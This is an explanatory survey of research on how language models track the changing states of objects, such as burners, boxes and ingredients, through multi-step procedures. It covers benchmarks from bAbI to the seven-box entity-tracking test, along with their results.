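# How Well Language Models Track the States of Objects Through Multi-Step Procedures

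## What it takes to know what is on, open, full or hot

State tracking means working out the current condition of a set of things from their starting condition and the changes since. People do it constantly, mostly without noticing. A cook who turned away from the stove a few minutes ago usually knows which burners are lit, and someone reading a recipe can tell at any line what is in the pot. Researchers test language models for the same ability, partly because following a story or computer code depends on it, and partly because language models have begun to direct robots in kitchens, where a lit burner or an open door matters.

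A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. It works from its context window, the text it can take in at one time, which holds the user's request and whatever the model has written so far. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning stays in the context window, where the model can use it later, and Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) treat it as a kind of memory in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*.

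A language-model planner is a language model, or a vision-language model that also takes in images, used to choose a robot's next high-level action, such as "open the fridge". Other software turns the choice into movement. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes Google's model of this type as a "high-level brain" that plans multi-step tasks and hands motor execution to a second model. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT Astra guided a humanoid robot through an unfamiliar kitchen. The model used a library of skills (walking, picking things up, opening drawers) to gather coffee bags and throw out cartons that had gone bad. The robot's view changed with every move, so the current camera image alone could not show what the robot had already done.

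### One supper, step by step

An entity is a thing whose condition can change during a procedure, such as a pot, a door or a burner. An attribute is one way an entity can vary, such as whether it is on or off, open or closed, full or empty, hot or cold, or where it is. The state is the value of every attribute of every relevant entity at one moment, and an update is a change to the state, whether a step or a physical process causes it. *Reasoning about Actions and State Changes by Injecting Commonsense Knowledge* (Tandon, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2018) defines the task for written procedures in much this way. The system receives a paragraph and lists of entities and properties, and must give every property's value after each sentence. In the paper, any event that changes the world counts as an action, even roots absorbing water.

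Suppose a person or robot makes pasta in eleven steps. A pan is already on the right burner. In the table, bold marks a change stated in the step, italics mark a change the reader has to infer, and plain type marks a value carried over from the row above.

| Step | Left burner | Right burner | Fridge door | Pot | Pan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | off | off | closed | empty, cold | empty, cold |
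| 1. Fill the pot with water | off | off | closed | **full**, cold | empty, cold |
| 2. Put the pot on the left burner | off | off | closed | full, cold | empty, cold |
| 3. Turn the left burner on | **on** | off | closed | full, *heating* | empty, cold |
| 4. Open the fridge | on | off | **open** | full, heating | empty, cold |
| 5. Take out the sauce | on | off | open | full, heating | empty, cold |
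| 6. Pour the sauce into the pan | on | off | open | full, heating | **holds sauce**, cold |
| 7. Turn the right burner on | on | **on** | open | full, heating | holds sauce, *heating* |
| 8. Cook the pasta | on | on | open | full, *hot* | holds sauce, *hot* |
| 9. Drain the pasta | on | on | open | *empty*, hot | holds sauce, hot |
| 10. Turn the left burner off | **off** | on | open | empty, hot | holds sauce, hot |
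| 11. Serve | off | on | open | empty, hot | *little or no sauce*, hot |

Supper is on the table. The right burner is still on, the fridge is still open, and the pot is empty but hot enough to burn a hand. The right burner last appeared in step 7, and the fridge in step 4.

The table leaves out location to stay readable, so steps 2 and 5, which only move things, seem to change nothing. A real tracker would have to include location. The pot heats at step 3 because it stands on the left burner, so a tracker that had lost the pot's location would also get its temperature wrong.

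### The same thing as a formula

The table has a compact mathematical form. Write s(t) for the state after t steps and a(t) for the action that comes next. A transition function T takes the two together and returns the next state:

s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t))

Given the row for step 8 and the action "drain the pasta", T returns the row for step 9. State tracking applies T repeatedly, each time to its previous result and the next action. For the supper, s(11) = T(…T(T(s(0), a(0)), a(1))…, a(10)), which takes eleven applications of T. Rezaee and colleagues use "depth" for the number of updates between the starting description and the question.

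*Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025), which uses chess as its test case, notes that the starting state, the sequence of actions and the transition function (the rule for how each action changes the state) together determine the final state. A tracker needs all three. If the oven had been on before step 1, nothing in the procedure would have turned it off, so a tracker that knew every step but assumed the oven was off at the start would be wrong about it at the end.

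T also has to cover changes that the cook doesn't make directly. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024), Wang, Todd and colleagues split each transition into changes driven by the action and changes driven by the environment. In their example, the action turns on the tap above a cup in a sink, and the environment then fills the cup. A stove elsewhere in the room stays the same. Similarly, in step 3 of the supper, the burner comes on and then heats the pot.

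Updates differ in how much they depend on the old state. A set update, such as "turn the burner off", gives the same result whatever the old state was, while the result of a relative update, such as pressing a single on/off button, depends on it. A swap update exchanges the values of two entities. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) bases a scale of difficulty on distinctions like these. The formula also assumes a known starting state and a full list of actions, which a robot in a shared kitchen seldom has. The state a planner assumes is called its belief, and it can differ from the actual state.

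### Changes nobody mentions, and things that stay as they were

The table's seven attributes (three for the burners and the fridge door, two each for the pot and the pan) give 77 values over eleven steps. The steps state six changes outright. Six more are implied effects, meaning unstated changes that the reader must infer. The other 65 values persist.

Readers need knowledge from outside the text to infer implied effects. No step in the supper mentions the pot becoming empty, so the reader has to know what draining does. Whether an effect is stated or implied depends partly on wording, since "tip the pot out into a colander" comes close to stating what "drain the pasta" implies. Still, everyday instructions leave a great deal unstated. Tandon, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2020), in *A Dataset for Tracking Entities in Open Domain Procedural Text*, asked people to describe what changed at each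 step of how-to articles, in the form "attribute of entity was X before and Y afterwards". About 40% of the entities in these descriptions were not mentioned in the articles. Knives and cutting boards were typical examples. A model that misses such a change may have an accurate record of the steps and lack only the relevant knowledge about kitchens.

The 65 values that persist look like the easy part. They gave the first researchers in artificial intelligence a surprising amount of trouble, under the name of the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They wanted a machine to reason about actions in formal logic, and found that describing what an action changes was not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the difficulty with two rules:

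- After painting an object a colour, the object has that colour.
- After moving an object to a place, the object is in that place.

If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden, anyone would conclude that a blue object is now in the garden. Suppose a program has only two rules, that painting an object changes its colour and that moving it changes its position. Strict logic then proves only that the object is in the garden, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object also changes its colour. The obvious fix is to add a rule for each property that an action leaves alone, such as "moving does not affect colour" or "painting does not affect position". Logicians call these rules frame axioms. With M actions and N properties, a programmer needs nearly M times N of them, since most actions leave most properties alone. The supper would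 need 65 if each of its steps counts as its own kind of action.

It is better to have a single default, known in the encyclopedia as the common sense law of inertia, by which we assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence that it does not. Classical logic cannot express a rule with an open-ended list of exceptions, because new facts never cancel old conclusions. Researchers therefore built other logics in which they can, and according to the encyclopedia, the technical problem is more or less solved. Ordinary programs mostly avoid the problem by changing only the entries that an action affects, which is also how one fills in a table like the one above.

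The default can go wrong in two ways that matter in a kitchen. First, an action can have indirect effects. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a cup from a cupboard and updates the cup's location, but not that of the spoon resting in it. Second, some things change over time without any action. An untouched burner stays on, but an untouched hot pot cools down, and the food in an open fridge slowly warms. Somebody who returns an hour after supper should expect the right burner to be on and the pot to be cold, although no step has mentioned either since.

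Anything a language model has learned about which conditions last and which fade comes from text and other training data, rather than from hand-written frame axioms (rules stating what each action leaves unchanged). If one step opens the fridge door and the next seven don't mention it, the model has to take that omission as a reason to think the door is still open.

### Recall, planning and knowing what is dangerous

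Several other abilities are easy to mistake for state tracking, because the same wrong action can result when any of them fails.

Recall is the ability closest to state tracking. If step 3 turns on the left burner and step 10 turns it off, a model can answer "Which burner did step 3 turn on?" by finding one sentence, but it will get "Is the left burner on now?" wrong if it stops at step 3. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) says that the models that now dominate are very good at looking up earlier text in the context window, and that this is conceptually distinct from maintaining a state that changes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard test that describes the contents of seven boxes, with an apple in Box 0 and a peach in Box 1. If the question about Box 1 came immediately, a model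 could answer it by finding one phrase. But before the question, someone puts a watch into Box 1 and moves the apple there from Box 0, so the right answer is peach, watch and apple, which no single sentence in the text lists together.

Rezaee and colleagues tested whether models that are now old could read a described state and track changes to it. In one task, three people hold an apple, a banana or nothing, and trade what they hold. GPT-3.5 was always right about what someone held before any trade, but it was right only 62% of the time after one trade and 25% after three, which is no better than guessing among three options. The newer GPT-4o stayed at 96% or above through ten swaps on a similar task, in which people swap places in a line. Writing out the reasoning helped some of the models in between. It raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy on the line task after ten swaps from 52%, roughly a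 coin toss, to 84%.

A model can also appear to track an object's state when it is only recalling a sentence. Only one sentence in the supper example is about switching the right burner, so a model can answer "is it on?" correctly by finding that sentence, without following the other steps. A correct answer on a short procedure with few changes is therefore weak evidence of tracking.

Planning means finding actions that lead from the present state to a goal, whereas tracking means working out the state that results from given actions. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests the two separately, calling planning "action sequencing" and tracking "transition modeling" (predicting what an action does to the state). Planning depends on tracking, since a planner that mistakes an open fridge for a closed one will tell the robot to open it again. Li and colleagues found that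 models often added steps towards goals they had already achieved. The plan alone does not always show whether such a model lost track of the state or tracked it correctly but planned badly.

The definition of tracking does not include knowing that a state is dangerous. A hazard state is one that can cause harm if nobody corrects it, and the lit right burner becomes one when the cook leaves the room. Being able to plan does not give a model this knowledge either. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026), Zhang, Qu and colleagues report that the best planner they tested failed to produce a valid plan on only 0.4% of tasks but gave dangerous plans on about 28%.

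A robot might finish serving and leave the kitchen with the right burner lit for two different reasons. Its planner may have recorded the burner as off, perhaps because step 10 turned off "the burner" and the planner mixed up left and right. This could happen even if it has a rule against leaving a flame unattended. Alternatively, the planner may have recorded the burner as on but not treated that as a problem. A better record of the state would help only in the first case. One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask the planner, before the robot leaves, whether the right burner is on.

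## Changes that recipes and process descriptions leave unstated

Procedural text, which describes a sequence of steps or a natural process, rarely states every change, unlike most puzzles that test state tracking. Starting in 2015, researchers built datasets to test how well models track both stated and implied changes, first in invented stories and later in recipes, science paragraphs and how-to articles.

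### A muffin recipe with the gaps filled in

*Simulating Action Dynamics with Neural Process Networks* (Bosselut, Levy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a recipe with the instruction to add blueberries to a muffin mix and bake for half an hour. Readers know that the blueberries are then in the oven and getting hotter, though the recipe leaves both facts unstated. The table below extends this example to six steps, starting with batter in a bowl and a cold oven.

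| Step | Changes the text states | Changes the reader has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Heat the oven | oven hot | oven on |
| 2. Rinse the blueberries | none | blueberries clean; blueberries wet |
| 3. Fold them into the batter | blueberries in batter | blueberries in bowl; spoon dirty |
| 4. Spoon the batter into a tin | batter in tin | blueberries in tin; tin full; bowl empty |
| 5. Bake for 25 minutes | none | tin in oven; tin hot; batter gone; muffins exist; muffins hot |
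| 6. Leave the muffins on a rack | muffins on rack | tin empty; muffins cool |

The text states four changes and leaves fifteen for the reader to infer. The list is incomplete because it omits opening and closing the oven door.

Some of these inferences need only the meaning of a verb, as when rinsing makes the blueberries clean. Others also need the earlier steps. The blueberries reach the tin in step 4 only because they went into the batter in step 3. In step 5 the batter stops existing and muffins take its place, although the word "muffins" first appears in step 6. The muffins then cool without anyone acting on them, which Wang, Todd and colleagues would classify as a change driven by the environment. The oven is still on at the end because no step turns it off.

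### One rule, repeated many times

The best-known early test had far smaller gaps. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, wrote a program that simulates characters walking between rooms and handling objects, and that turns the events into short stories with questions. They named the resulting set of twenty tasks bAbI. The first three tasks concern a single attribute, location:

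- In task 1, Mary goes to the bathroom and later to the office, and the question is where Mary is.
- In task 2, John is in the playground and picks up a football, and the question is where the football is.
- In task 3, John carries an apple from the office to the kitchen, and the question is where the apple was before the kitchen.

The stories for these tasks average 6, 16 and 52 sentences, according to *What's my model inside of?* (2024). Weston and colleagues mark each one-word answer right or wrong and count 95% as a pass, a threshold they call arbitrary. In 2015 an LSTM, a standard network that reads text in order and keeps a running memory, got 50%, 20% and 20% on the three tasks. Their best Memory Network, which stores a story's sentences and searches them, got 100% on all three, but they had trained it with the relevant sentences marked for each question.

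A year later, *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (Henaff, Weston and colleagues, 2016) described EntNet, a network that passed all twenty tasks without that help but was trained on ten times as many examples. Its error rates were 0% on task 1, 0.1% on task 2 and 4.1% on task 3.

The bAbI stories do contain one kind of implied effect, which is that carried objects move with whoever carries them. Henaff and colleagues explain how EntNet can handle it, using two sentences: Mary picks up the ball, and Mary goes to the garden. The network has a set of memory slots, and training can lead it to use one for each entity. For every new sentence it computes a number between 0 and 1 for each slot, called a gate, which sets how far the sentence may change that slot:

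g = σ(s·w + s·h)

Here s is the sentence as a list of numbers, w is the slot's fixed label, h is what the slot currently holds, and σ is a function that maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The products s·w and s·h are large when the sentence matches the label or the contents. The first sentence mentions the ball, so it matches the label of the ball's slot, and the network records there that Mary has the ball. The second sentence mentions Mary but not the ball. Because Mary is now part of the slot's contents, the gate opens again and the network changes the ball's location to the garden.

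The blueberries that move to the tin inside the batter pose a similar problem. A network trained on bAbI can learn that an object moves with whatever carries it because the training examples show this constantly. Weston and colleagues designed the tasks so that the training examples contain all the common sense needed for the test. The dataset has about 131,000 sentences, but only about 3,200 are distinct, so each appears some 40 times on average. Weston and colleagues warned that the tasks were "not a substitute for real data".

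### The same networks on natural text

Dalvi Mishra, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Tracking State Changes in Procedural Text*, tested state tracking on less repetitive text. They asked crowdworkers to describe processes such as photosynthesis in their own words, which produced 488 paragraphs about 183 processes. For each paragraph, annotators recorded whether each thing existed and where it was, before the process started and after every sentence. The dataset, ProPara, has 81,345 of these labels and about 3,300 sentences, nearly all of them different.

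Models are scored on three kinds of question: whether something comes into existence, disappears or moves during the process, at which step it does so, and where. EntNet answered 51.6% of the first kind correctly, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 51.0%. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues built a stronger model, ProGlobal, which reads the whole paragraph for each entity and carries its previous prediction forward to the next step. Four years later, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural Text Understanding via Scene-Wise Evolution*, did better with SGR, which updates a single representation of the whole scene after each sentence instead of tracking each entity separately.

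| Question about a change | EntNet | ProGlobal (2018) | SGR (2022) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it happen? | 51.6% | 63.0% | 79.9% | 91.7% |
| At which step? | 18.8% | 36.4% | 55.1% | 87.7% |
| Where? | 7.8% | 35.9% | 43.5% | 63.0% |
| All questions | 26.0% | 45.4% | 59.2% | 79.7% |

The figures for people are an upper estimate, based on the annotator who agreed best with the others on each paragraph. They are low for "where" partly because annotators often chose different words for a location, or disagreed about it. The gap between SGR and people is widest, at about 33 points, for identifying the step at which something changes. This matters for a planner, which needs the state at a particular moment. For example, a robot about to pick up the tin needs to know whether it is hot at that step.

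Later papers also test whether models can identify what goes into a process as a whole, what comes out, what turns into what, and what moves. They score the answers by F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's predictions that are right) with recall (the share of the true answers it finds). ProGlobal scored 51.9 and SGR 72.2. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge-Aware Procedural Text Understanding with Multi-Stage Training*, put human performance at 83.9.

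### Is it the missing information or the unfamiliar words?

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues attribute at least part of EntNet's collapse to a mismatch between the model and ProPara, so the collapse doesn't prove that implied effects defeat models that can otherwise track states. EntNet suits a setting with many examples of a few situations and a small vocabulary, and ProPara has neither. A quarter of the words in its test paragraphs appear nowhere in the paragraphs available for training and tuning.

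An analysis of ProGlobal's mistakes provides separate evidence that unstated changes cause errors. Of the 100 mistakes Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined, 37 involved something that came into existence or disappeared without the text saying so. In one paragraph, fuel goes into a generator, which turns mechanical energy into electrical energy, and the reader has to infer that the fuel is used up. Another 27 mistakes were wrong or imprecise locations, and 13 came from complicated sentences.

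In a sample of 50 cases from ProPara, Zhang, Geng and colleagues found that the paragraph did not explicitly connect the entity to its locations in 32% and did not explicitly state the entity's changes in 26%. Their example is a paragraph about fossils, in which an animal dies, its soft tissues decompose and its bones remain. The bones start out inside the animal, but this is not stated in the paragraph.

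Giving models knowledge from outside the paragraph clearly helps, but the gains are too small to suggest that missing facts explain most of the errors. Zhang and colleagues gave their model, KoaLa, facts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge that includes the fact that bones are part of an animal. KoaLa scored 70.4 F1 with those facts and 67.7 without them. SGR gained only 0.6 points from the same database, compared with 3.5 points from starting with BERT, a language model that had already learned from a large amount of general text.

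The common sense law of inertia, the default that things stay as they are, can also spread the error from one missed change to other steps. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues built a second model, ProLocal, which reads each sentence separately. A fixed rule then copies every known location forwards and backwards through the paragraph until it reaches a change. In a short text on photosynthesis, ProLocal did not detect that water, light and carbon dioxide cease to exist separately when they "combine into a mixture", so the rule kept all three in the leaf to the end. ProLocal answered 34.0% of all questions correctly, well below ProGlobal, and Dalvi Mishra and colleagues suggest that the spread of such errors may be one reason.

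Some of ProGlobal's other mistakes are predictions of impossible changes. In a paragraph about hydroelectric power, it predicted that water moved from "the water" to "gravity". In 2018, Tandon and colleagues added commonsense rules that exclude such predictions. For instance, a thing has to exist before it can move or disappear, and nothing can come into existence twice without disappearing in between. They also used large collections of text to estimate which changes are likely. Turbines, for example, seldom move from place to place. Their model, ProStruct, scored 54.5 F1, 2.6 points higher than ProGlobal.

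One of their rules forbids any change to an entity before the paragraph mentions it. Whether this rule is suitable depends on what a dataset counts as a change. It suits ProPara, whose annotators chose entities from the text, but it would exclude the dirty spoon in step 3 of the muffin recipe.

### Heat, cleanliness and mixtures

ProPara has no labels for temperature, so a model could get a perfect score without being able to tell whether an object is hot. The dataset of Bosselut and colleagues, usually called Recipes, labels six attributes of each ingredient: location, temperature, cleanliness, shape, cookedness, and composition, meaning whether the ingredient has become part of a mixture.

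Workers labelled each of 384 cooking verbs with the attributes it changes and the resulting states. For example, "wash" makes an ingredient clean, and "refrigerate" makes it cold and puts it in the refrigerator. A program then labelled about 66,000 training recipes by searching for these verbs and ingredient names. Workers labelled another 875 recipes by hand for tuning and testing.

Bosselut and colleagues score whether a model identifies the ingredients that a step affects and whether it predicts the right changes and end states. They reduce the second score for errors about which ingredients changed. Their own model reached 55.4 F1 on identifying ingredients. Averaged over the six attributes, it scored 44.7 F1 on the changes and 55.1% on the end states.

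Mixtures caused the most trouble when the model had to identify ingredients. It found an ingredient 75% of the time when the ingredient was still separate, but only 20% of the time once it had gone into a mixture. For the step "Top pizza with jalapeno peppers", the model selected only the jalapeños. The correct answer also includes the crust, the sauce, the three cheeses, the onion and the chicken, because they are all now part of the pizza. Similarly, a model that treats "the batter" in step 4 as a new object will wrongly record the blueberries as still in the bowl.

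In later work on Recipes, Zhang, Geng and colleagues found that the automatic labels were very noisy, so they kept only 866 recipes with human labels and split them again for training and testing. They also scored only changes of location. KoaLa reached 56.1 F1 on this version, and SGR reached 58.4 in 2022 but still missed about half of the location changes. Neither score is comparable with the 2017 scores. The later comparisons don't cover temperature or cleanliness, so the evidence on those in this dataset is older.

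The six attributes in Recipes don't cover whether something is on or off, or open or closed. The entities are all ingredients, so they don't include the oven, the tin or the spoon.

### Things the text never names

In OpenPI, the 2020 dataset of how-to articles, Tandon and colleagues removed both limits by letting annotators describe a change in any attribute of any entity, whether or not the article named it. The annotators wrote 29,928 descriptions that passed checking, and only about 40% of the attributes they used had an equivalent in ProPara or Recipes. The most common words in the descriptions included "empty", "clean", "full", "hot" and "cold". About two thirds of the entities that the articles never mentioned were things a reader takes for granted, such as containers, surfaces and cooking tools.

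Free-form descriptions are hard to score. A program compares each description a model writes with the closest human one by counting the words they share. GPT-2, which Tandon and colleagues trained for the task, scored 16.1 F1. Some of its errors were only differences in wording, such as writing that the "craft" rather than the "boat" became steady. When the researchers judged about 200 predictions by hand, the score was roughly 10 points higher, which is still poor. About a third of the mistakes about entities involved something the text didn't name.

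Human annotators also missed some changes, and a judge who checked their descriptions added 8.5% more. About 40% of the additions were indirect effects. For example, when food was put in a freezer, annotators recorded that the food got colder but not that its container did. Another 35% or so were attributes that the annotators hadn't thought of, such as whether something was open or closed. The missed changes were few, but a model may lose marks for correctly predicting one, such as a cold container or an open door.

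Later researchers found other problems with the data and the scoring. *Understand the Dynamic World* (2023) reports correcting misspelled labels and removing descriptions with missing parts. *OpenPI-C* (2023) presents a cleaned version of the dataset. It also introduces a new measure, because the original measure rewarded models for repeating themselves.

*OPENPI2.0* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough revision. It groups different names for the same thing, such as "coffee maker" and "espresso machine", so that a model no longer loses marks for choosing the other name. It also splits the task into two parts. The model first names the entities and attributes that change. Then, given the correct entity and attribute, it supplies the values before and after.

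OpenAI's text-davinci-003 did best of three language models on these tasks. It scored 45.0 F1 for naming what changes anywhere in a procedure and 15.5 for naming what changes at each step. Its before and after values matched the human ones 22.5% of the time. As with ProPara, placing a change at the right step was harder than identifying that it happens.

These scores understate how well the model did. Zhang and colleagues checked its answers for 20 procedures by hand and judged 82% of the predicted changes correct, including many that the human descriptions lacked. Most of the incorrect predictions were for attributes that did not change. For the step "Purchase a blackboard eraser", the model correctly predicted a change in the eraser's location, but wrongly predicted changes in its cleanness, shape and size. The newer GPT-3.5 did worse, with 59% of its predicted changes correct. Both models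 also missed many changes that the human checker expected.

OPENPI2.0 gives one score for all attributes together, so it cannot show whether heat or openness is harder to track than location. All three models date from 2023 or earlier and are several generations behind those in use in late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

### Rain in the containers

The hardest changes to notice may be those that happen to one thing while the text is about another. Zhang, Xu and colleagues give an example with a four-step procedure for surviving in rainy woods: find shelter, set up containers in the open, stay dry during a rain, and stay hydrated. The person drinks in step 4, so the containers must have filled in step 3, while the person was sheltering. Step 3 doesn't mention the containers, so a reader has to remember that they are in the open and infer that the rain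 filled them.

The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to turn the procedure into a planning file, which formally lists what each action requires and changes. In the model's file, the containers held water as soon as they were set up, before any rain. The action of staying dry added no water to them and ended the rain. When the researchers gave the model a list of the important entities in each step beforehand, it added the missing effect to step 3. This is a single example, and the researchers left a larger experiment for later.

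They did run a larger test of a related idea, that writing out the state changes first might help a model answer questions about their consequences. In their example, a woman enters a dark room on a freezing, windy night, hangs a lit torch near the window and then opens the window. GPT-3.5 rated her chance of seeing the room at 5 out of 5, because the window would let in natural light. The researchers then asked how the window, the wind and the flames would each change. The model answered that the wind might disturb the flames, and lowered its rating to 3.

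The larger test used CREPE, a set of questions about whether an event becomes more likely, less likely or neither after each step of a procedure. When the prompt included a list of state changes, GPT-3.5's score rose from 34.8 to 39.2 on the development questions, which researchers use while adjusting a method, but only from 36.2 to 36.9 on the separate test questions. The torch example shows that such a list can help, but a gain of less than one point on the test questions is weak evidence that it usually does.

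The list worked slightly better when it covered only the most important entities, which also shortened the prompt. Zhang, Xu and colleagues define an entity's importance, or salience, as how much the procedure depends on it. An entity scores 5 if the task is impossible without it, and they kept only those the model rated 5. A glove for cutting tough branches scores 3, since a person can do the job without one. The filter suits questions about whether a procedure will succeed, but it could remove things that matter for safety. For example, the oven in the muffin recipe is no longer needed by step 6, so it would score low for that step even though it is still on.

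## Following objects through explicit moves

A model may get a recipe wrong because it failed to track the steps or because it hasn't learned what draining and baking do. Researchers can largely rule out the second cause by using texts that state every change, such as an object moving from one box to another. Wrong answers are then stronger evidence that the model failed to track the changes.

### Seven boxes

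*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) introduced the best-known test of this kind. Tang and colleagues later used it for the example with the peach, the watch and the apple. A program fills seven boxes with everyday objects, at most three to a box, and then makes twelve random changes. Each change puts objects into a box, takes them out or moves them to another box. In the basic version, the text always names the objects and the boxes.

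The table traces a shorter example with six changes, which Kim and Schuster put in the prompt to show models the format. The numbers in brackets give the order of the changes.

| Box | At the start | What happens to it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | car | car goes out (1), plane goes in (3) | plane |
| 1 | cross | nothing | cross |
| 2 | bag, machine | map arrives from Box 6 (4) | bag, machine, map |
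| 3 | paper, string | both go out (2), coat goes in (6) | coat |
| 4 | bill | bill goes out (5) | nothing |
| 5 | apple, cash, glass | nothing | apple, cash, glass |
| 6 | bottle, map | map leaves for Box 2 (4) | bottle |

The model is questioned about each of the seven boxes at the start and again after each of the twelve changes, so a full scenario has 7 × 13 = 91 questions. To answer, it completes a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". An answer is right only if it lists everything in the box and nothing else, in any order. At the end of the example, "the bag and the machine" would be wrong for Box 2.

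A model can get Boxes 1 and 5 right by copying the opening description. Such cases are common because each change affects at most two of the seven boxes. Kim and Schuster therefore report accuracy by the number of changes that have affected a box. They also separate boxes whose final contents match the opening description from those whose contents differ.

Scoring changed and unchanged boxes separately can lead to a very different assessment of a model. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal report that Llama 7B, an early model from Meta, answered 28.7% of all questions correctly. It scored 97.9% on boxes that nothing had affected and 4.3% on the others, so it was hardly tracking changes.

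### How copying passed for tracking

Kim and Schuster designed their test after re-examining a more optimistic result. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, had studied the language models BART and T5 using texts about seven beakers of coloured liquid. Each text describes what the beakers contain, then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix the liquids.

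Li and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict each beaker's contents from a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). The probe was right for about 75% of the beakers with both BART and T5, while assuming that no beaker ever changes would get 62.7% right. It got all seven beakers right at once in only 7.6% of cases for BART and 14.3% for T5. Li and colleagues concluded that the models represent a changing situation, at least approximately.

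Kim and Schuster then divided the beakers by what a correct answer required. In 62.7% of cases, the beaker's contents were the same as at the start. In another 24.9%, the beaker had been emptied, which can be inferred from a single instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker". The probe was right on 86.8% of these two groups combined, but on only 3.1% of the remaining cases, about an eighth of the total.

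The reanalysis shows that the 75% figure is poor evidence of tracking. It doesn't prove that BART and T5 lacked the ability, and Kim and Schuster say the experiment's setup could be at fault.

Their own test has no instruction to empty a box. "Remove the bill from Box 4" leaves Box 4 empty in the example, but a reader can't tell that without knowing that the bill was the only thing there. The objects are also in unpredictable places. A model may have learned from other texts that eggs often end up in bowls, but it can't have learned where to expect a map among seven numbered boxes.

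### Early results, and the effect of code

Kim and Schuster tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Google's Flan-T5. They compared the models with a program that guesses up to three objects from those mentioned in the same clauses as the box. On boxes whose contents had changed, only GPT-3.5 consistently beat this program. Even after seven changes to the same box, GPT-3.5 gave the full contents correctly more than 25% of the time. The other models mostly repeated the opening description.

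GPT-3.5 did nearly as well when the test scenarios used different words from the examples in the prompt, so it wasn't merely filling in a familiar template. It had more trouble with instructions to move the contents of one box to another without naming the objects. To follow such a move from Box 1 to Box 3, a model has to know what is in Box 1. GPT-3.5 still beat the guesses on these scenarios, but its lead soon shrank as the changes accumulated.

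With extra training, the smaller T5 learned the basic task almost perfectly. When trained only on sequences with at most two changes, it was still right in more than 45% of longer cases.

All the GPT-3.5 models were trained on a large amount of code, while GPT-3 was trained mainly on ordinary text. Some GPT-3.5 models were also trained with human feedback, but one without that training still did better than the GPT-3 models. Kim and Schuster therefore suspected that code made the difference. Programs change the values of variables, so learning to predict code may teach a model to follow such changes.

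OpenAI had published little about how it trained these models, so Kim and colleagues tested the idea on open models in 2024. They compared existing models with versions that developers had trained further on code. The extra training clearly helped Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size) and DeepSeek at 7 billion, but only slightly helped Llama 2 at 7 billion and Gemma at 8 billion. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama also trained to follow instructions, was right on 64.9% of boxes affected by at least one change.

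The code-trained models had also had more training than the models they were compared with. Additional training on mathematics brought no consistent benefit, which suggests that the kind of material matters. However, at least one of the mathematics datasets was far smaller than the code datasets, so the comparison isn't quite fair. The models are also several generations old now, so the results are little evidence of whether code still makes a difference.

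### People and models on the same stories

Kim and Schuster did not formally test people. They expected few people could keep seven boxes in mind, but they had no trouble with the task themselves when they could look back at the text. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) compared people and models directly, using short stories about somebody tidying a room. In one story, Mia puts a pen in a box and notices a coin in a drawer. She moves the coin to a basket, finds a wallet there, and puts the wallet in the box. The reader has to say where the coin is.

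This is a level 4 story, with three objects and three places. Level 1 has one object in one place, level 2 has one object that moves once, and level 3 has two objects and three places. Only models read level 5 stories, which have four objects and four places, because a pilot study had shown that level 4 was already demanding for people.

Drożdż and Heilbron used two question formats. In open recall, the reader names the object's location. In the choice format, the reader picks one of two continuations. For example, after Emma moves a wallet from a bag to a box, one continuation has her take it from the box and the other has her take it from the bag. Models don't have to write anything in the choice format, because the researchers check which continuation the model assigns a higher probability.

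The researchers recruited 48 native English speakers, who had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. For each format, they excluded the results of anyone who scored below 50% in it, which left 41 people for open recall and 43 for the choice.

| Format | People, level 1 | People, level 4 | People, all four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open recall | 87.2% | 65.0% | 75.3% |
| Choice of two | 89.0% | 76.0% | 79.3% |

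The formats differ in difficulty partly because guessing works half the time in the choice format but about a quarter of the time in open recall, since the stories use only four kinds of place. Someone who knew the answer in half the level 4 stories and guessed in the rest would score about 63% on open recall and 75% in the choice format, close to the actual figures. People's scores did not depend significantly on how recently the story had mentioned the object. Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that the number of things to follow caused the decline, rather than the length of the story.

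Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion), both from 2024, scored close to 100% at every level. Among the smaller Pythia models, accuracy in the choice format rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. Drożdż and Heilbron place the start of human-level tracking at 410 million parameters. Kim and colleagues had found clear gains from training on code in Llama 2 at 13 billion parameters, about 30 times as many.

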